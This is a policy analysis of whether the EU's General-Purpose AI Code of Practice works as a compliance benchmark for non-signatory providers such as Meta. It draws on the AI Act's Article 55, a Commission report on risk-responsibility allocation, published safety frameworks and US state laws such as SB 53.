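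Some critics find enforcement too slow and also criticise the resources behind it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In November, three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter whose supporters include two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market.

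The letter's supporters also complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for example about training compute and evaluation results. Signatories' model reports, non-signatories' gap analyses and replies to requests for information are all declarations of this kind.

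## Has the Code become the benchmark for everyone?

The AI Office probably uses the Code as its benchmark for judging companies that never signed it, at least on safety, although no published decision confirms this. The Code does not legally bind those companies. Companies inside and outside the Code share a core of safety practices, but most of these practices are older than the Code, so the overlap alone doesn't show that non-signatories are following it.

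### Why the Code cannot bind outsiders

EU legislators did not enact the Code, and the Act lets providers demonstrate compliance by alternative means, an option that would be pointless if the Code applied to everyone. One of the Code's own objectives, in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, is to help the AI Office assess providers "who choose to rely on the Code".

Following the Code does not conclusively show that a signatory complies with the Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) concludes that the Code "cannot discharge a duty", because Article 40(1) of the Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards. It would therefore be strange to treat departing from the Code as proof that a non-signatory has breached the Act.

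The Omnibus then abolished the Commission's power to give a code general validity. The reason, given in Recital 41 (reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*), is that the EU should adopt uniform conditions "only where strictly necessary". After that change, a court could hardly interpret Article 55 as making the Code binding.

*From Code to Compliance*, a brief by Soder and Prović (2025) for the think tank interface, takes the opposing view. It describes the Code's procedures as "quasi-binding" for any company that wants access to the EU market, because alternative means may attract more scrutiny and most providers will therefore prefer the Code. This prediction about incentives is reasonable, but the Code is still not law, and a company may use other means if it accepts any extra scrutiny.

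The Commission still has one way to make detailed rules for all providers. Under Article 56(9), which the Omnibus did not change, it may adopt "common rules" for Articles 53 and 55 if a code proves inadequate, and these would bind Meta as much as OpenAI. The Commission found the Code adequate in 2025, so it would first have to reverse that finding. It could do so, because the adopted text of the Omnibus (Council of the European Union, 2026) requires it to keep evaluating whether codes achieve their objectives.

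### How the Code can fill the Act's open terms

A better argument for the Code's legal influence is that Article 55 needs interpretation. The article requires providers to evaluate models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Whoever applies these terms to a particular case must decide what they mean, and the Code, which the Commission and the AI Board have both endorsed, is the most detailed interpretation available.

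In *Grimaldi*, a 1989 case about occupational diseases, the Court of Justice held that national judges must consider the Commission's non-binding recommendations when these help to interpret binding law. The Code has a weaker status than a Commission recommendation, but a judge could still consult it.

Suppose Northmere, the invented non-signatory, protected its model only against amateur hackers. An official could call this inadequate, citing the Code as evidence of the threat, because its drafters and signatories expect attacks by a professional team with €1 million. Northmere could reply with its own evidence, which would be irrelevant if the Code were law. For instance, it could show that its model is no better than ones anyone can download, so nobody would spend €1 million to steal it.

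"State of the art" refers to what the best practitioners do, so signatories can raise the standard for outsiders by following the Code. Once most leading developers test their models in a certain way, another developer will struggle to argue that a cruder test is state of the art. But the state of the art can also advance beyond the Code, whose text dates from July 2025. If researchers publish a better test in 2026, an outsider that uses it may meet Article 55 more fully than a signatory that doesn't.

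The argument doesn't work for every measure. It gives little support to the Copyright chapter's complaints procedure, for example, because Article 53 contains no open term that obviously calls for one. It also fails where developers have no common practice for the Code to record. In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that providers' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Little in that field is "standardised" yet, with or without the Code.

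### What the AI Office compares outsiders with

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, writes that the Code "informs" how the Commission assesses non-signatories' alternative approaches. This is consistent with the Commission's suggestion of a gap analysis and with Mätzler's account of what the AI Office expects.

The requests for information sent in August 2026 are weaker evidence. The AI Office chose the recipients because documents were missing or contact was poor, not because their measures differed from the Code's. Its safety questions covered topics in the Code, such as security and outside evaluators, but it could have asked them under Article 55 alone.

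#### The report on Commitment 8

The most detailed official reading of any part of the Code is the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The department that includes the AI Office published it on 28 October. It deals with Commitment 8 of the safety chapter, which concerns who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. Under Measure 8.1, signatories must define and allocate four responsibilities:

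- oversight, which means supervising how the company manages risk, for example through a committee of the board;
- ownership, which means managing the risks themselves, for example as head of research;
- support and monitoring, which means helping the risk owners and keeping watch on their work;
- assurance, which means checking for the board that the whole process is adequate, for example through internal auditors.

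Measure 8.2 requires signatories to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture.

The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. It interprets the measure much as a lawyer would interpret legislation, by the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also applies two general principles of EU law: proportionality, under which a rule may demand no more than its aim justifies, and *effet utile*, which favours the reading that makes a rule work in practice. The report then compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries and uses the results to set priorities and, for Measure 8.1, to draw up a detailed checklist.

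For example, suppose a developer with 40 employees wants its head of research to both own the risks and provide the assurance. The measure lists the two roles separately, and this wording suggests different jobs but doesn't quite rule out one person doing both. The surrounding text requires a signatory to describe the allocation in its safety framework, so the AI Office will see it. The measure's purpose is decisive, because assurance should catch the risk owner's mistakes, and the head of research cannot do that for their own decisions. Under proportionality, the company could hire an outside auditor instead of creating a new department.

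#### Does the reading carry over to Article 55?

The report's research question is "How should Commitment 8 be interpreted?", so it interprets the Code, not the Act. Under the same methods, the ordinary meaning of Article 55 offers very little guidance, because the article does not address how a company divides responsibility. A signatory without an assurance function has broken a commitment that Meta, as a non-signatory, never made.

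The reasoning about purpose applies better to providers that haven't signed the Code. Article 55(1)(b) requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and an official may reasonably distrust an assessment that no independent party has checked. The comparison with other industries doesn't depend on the Code either. If nuclear operators separate the people who run a reactor from those who audit its safety, the reason for doing so applies equally to an AI developer that hasn't signed.

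An official could therefore ask Meta who checks the decision to release a model, which its framework leaves to a senior executive, and Meta would need a good answer. But the official could not treat the lack of a post called "assurance" as a breach by itself. They would have to explain how the gap made the risk assessment or mitigation worse.

The Commission has published a checklist for one commitment in the voluntary Code, but apparently nothing as detailed on what makes an alternative means of compliance "adequate". A non-signatory that wants to know what officials expect will therefore end up reading guidance written for signatories. This may do more than any legal argument to make the Code the AI Office's benchmark.

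An actual decision would be much better evidence. If the Commission rejected an outsider's measure mainly because it differed from the Code's, or accepted one that looked nothing like the Code's, companies would know how much freedom they have. The Commission had published neither kind of decision by early December 2026.

### What companies outside the Code do

Companies' safety frameworks are the easiest practice to compare because many are public. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies, including Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, that had published one by December 2025. METR had already counted the same twelve in March, four months before the Code was finished.

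METR's list of twelve companies with published frameworks does not closely match the list of Code signatories. Meta and NVIDIA are on it but have not signed the Code. IBM and Mistral have signed but are not on it; they may have unpublished frameworks, or no systemic-risk model that would require one.

Chinese developers mostly lack public safety frameworks. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish such frameworks, and 20 had joined the pledge by late 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 had not kept their promise, including all three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents and found a safety framework for only one of the five from companies incorporated in China. It notes that the others may have practices they don't document publicly. The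 index also covers products built on models, so it offers little direct evidence about Articles 53 and 55.

#### Comparisons with the Code

A published framework may still be far from the Code's measures. The mapping by Stelling, Yang and colleagues used a March 2025 draft of the Code. The practices it found existed before anyone could sign the Code, so signing can't have caused them. The Future of Life Institute's later tables cover only particular topics.

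*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, not from the Code. A company that combined the best current practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The paper found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them.

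A low score on these criteria doesn't mean that a company falls short of the Code, and aviation has had decades to develop its methods. Vague wording in the frameworks is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to show that the whole industry follows the Code. Meta, for example, commits to outside evaluation "where appropriate", which is compatible with the Code's rule but also with never using an outside evaluator.

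The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considered it too early to say how the Code and California's SB 53 affect companies' risk management. Since then, the best example of the Code's influence has come from a signatory, OpenAI, whose governance framework largely follows the order of the safety chapter. The Code can also influence developers that haven't signed it, because METR has put an example framework based mainly on the safety chapter in the public domain, where any developer can copy it.

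### Older promises and American laws

The timing suggests that the common core came from the industry's earlier promises rather than from the Code. Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the published or announced frameworks came in 2025, but the companies that signed in Seoul had already promised to publish theirs by the next summit, in Paris in February of that year. Meta's first framework appeared that month.

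Soder and Prović also think the Code formalises existing international norms more than it exports new ones. They make an exception for the copyright measures, which come from specifically European law.

American states have written the same practices into law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly the same text as California's SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. It identifies four measures that recur in American and international rules, including a safety framework that the developer keeps up to date.

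State law gives a non-signatory stronger reasons than the Code to maintain such a framework. Under California's SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation (METR, 2026). *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) names xAI among the developers that California's rules cover. Meta is probably covered too, if one of its models exceeds the law's computing threshold.

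The differences between the Code and SB 53 offer a rough test of which one outsiders follow. The last column describes Meta's public documents.

| Topic | SB 53 | The Code | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required and published | Required; sent to the AI Office | Published |
| Harmful manipulation | Not a listed catastrophic risk | Must be assessed | Not one of its three risk areas |
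| Outside evaluators | Developer describes its approach | Required, with two exceptions | "Where appropriate" |
| First incident report | Generally within 15 days | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No deadline stated |
| Copyright opt-outs | Not covered | Detailed measures | General reference to web protocols |

Meta's public record matches the Code where SB 53 has similar requirements, but mostly not on requirements found only in the Code. This is evidence from one company, and Meta may do more in private. Still, it fits the view that providers outside the Code follow the requirements it shares with the state laws, but not the ones it adds.

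State laws are sometimes more explicit than the Code. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act expressly cover risks from a company's internal use of its own models, and require confidential quarterly summaries of its risk assessments. The Code leaves signatories discretion over the details. Even so, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) calls the state laws "minimal" and finds that they leave developers a lot of freedom in what to report. If Meta started reporting regularly on its internal use of models, SB 53 would be a more likely cause than the Code.

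The American laws explain the recent behaviour of outsiders better than the Code does, but they can't explain how the convergence began, because the frameworks came first. The Code's influence should be clearest in copyright, because neither the Seoul promises nor SB 53 has similar provisions. Meta and xAI both refused the Code's copyright chapter, and neither has published an equivalent policy.

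### Too weak or too strict?

Even if the Code is widely used as a benchmark, its standard is disputed. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre brief by Torchio and Goodger (2025), describes a split between experts who think the Code overstretches the Act and rightsholders and civil society groups who think it gives providers too much leeway. Torchio and Goodger call the text an acceptable compromise but lean towards the second group. They object that developers need not send full reports to the AI Office until a model's release, that the drafters removed protections for whistleblowers, and that the copyright measures largely concern web crawling and neglect other ways of collecting data.

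They also cite the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which reported that industry had privileged access to the drafting. Siméon Campos of the non-profit SaferAI, in a talk titled *The EU Code of Practice*, mentions more than ten workshops with model providers. The Act partly justifies this access, since it lets the AI Office invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code while others "may support" the process. Developers also know their models best. Still, their influence gives the AI Office a reason not to assume that a provider outside the Code has done enough to comply with the Act if it matches the Code.

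Martino Lena objects instead that providers decide for themselves what is relevant to disclose and how to describe it. Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life cycle where developers make value judgements, so that officials could compare developers' choices. GovAI likewise wants providers to report in a standard format how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

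These criticisms matter for outsiders because a benchmark works only where it is precise. An official can compare Northmere's seven-day deadline for reporting incidents with the Code's two days. But if the Code requires "adequate" access for evaluators, the comparison only replaces one open-ended term with another.

The argument that the Code is too strict rests partly on whom it covers. Its drafters wrote the safety chapter with five to 15 providers in mind, but Soder and Prović estimated in July 2025 that about 33 models exceeded the computing threshold. One provider can have several models, so the mismatch is smaller than these figures suggest, but it will grow as training gets cheaper.

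Meta's refusal to sign the Code is good evidence that the Code isn't compulsory. It doesn't show that the Code isn't a benchmark, because officials can still compare Meta's measures with the Code's.

### Harmonised standards as the Code's successor

The legislators designed the Code to be temporary, so providers may rely on it only "until a harmonised standard is published". For the duties that such a standard covers, the Act, read literally, would then require signatories to follow the standard or prove compliance by alternative means, as Meta does now.

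No such standard for general-purpose models is close to ready. The Commission doesn't appear to have asked the European standardisation bodies for one. Under the Omnibus, it must request further standards "without undue delay", but only for high-risk AI systems. Torchio and Goodger estimate that the AI Act standards already under way need up to three years. If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models in early 2027 and the work took as long, it would be ready around 2030.

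A standard would help outsiders more than the Code can. A company could follow it without signing anything and would get the presumption of conformity that even signatories lack today. The standard would probably be based on the Code, however, because the Code is the most detailed text available and signatories have built their procedures around it. A company that dislikes one of the Code's measures might therefore find it later in the standard, where it would carry more legal weight. The standard would also influence the Code, since Article 56(8) requires the AI Office to encourage revisions of the Code in light of emerging standards.

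### What an outsider gains by defending its own measure

A non-signatory's easiest option is to copy the Code's measures without signing. It then has little to explain, but it takes on most of the Code's burden and gets no credit for commitments if the Commission fines it. If it instead argues that a different measure works equally well, it can keep a method that suits its models, and the dispute is then about whether that measure achieves what the Act requires.

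Suppose Northmere has no internal auditors, but pays an outside firm to examine its risk management twice a year and report directly to the board. To show that this matches the assurance required under Commitment 8, Northmere could produce a report in which the firm found that engineers had skipped a test, along with the board's order to delay the release until they ran it. A signatory whose audit department has never delayed a release would have weaker evidence. If the Commission rejected Northmere's measure merely for being different from the Code's, Northmere could also present its evidence to a court.

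The argument is most useful for measures that are costly to copy or badly suited to the company. It can also help beyond a single case, because the AI Office regularly reviews the Code. The next version, or the eventual standard, could include an alternative that has worked in practice, and the company that developed it would then already comply.
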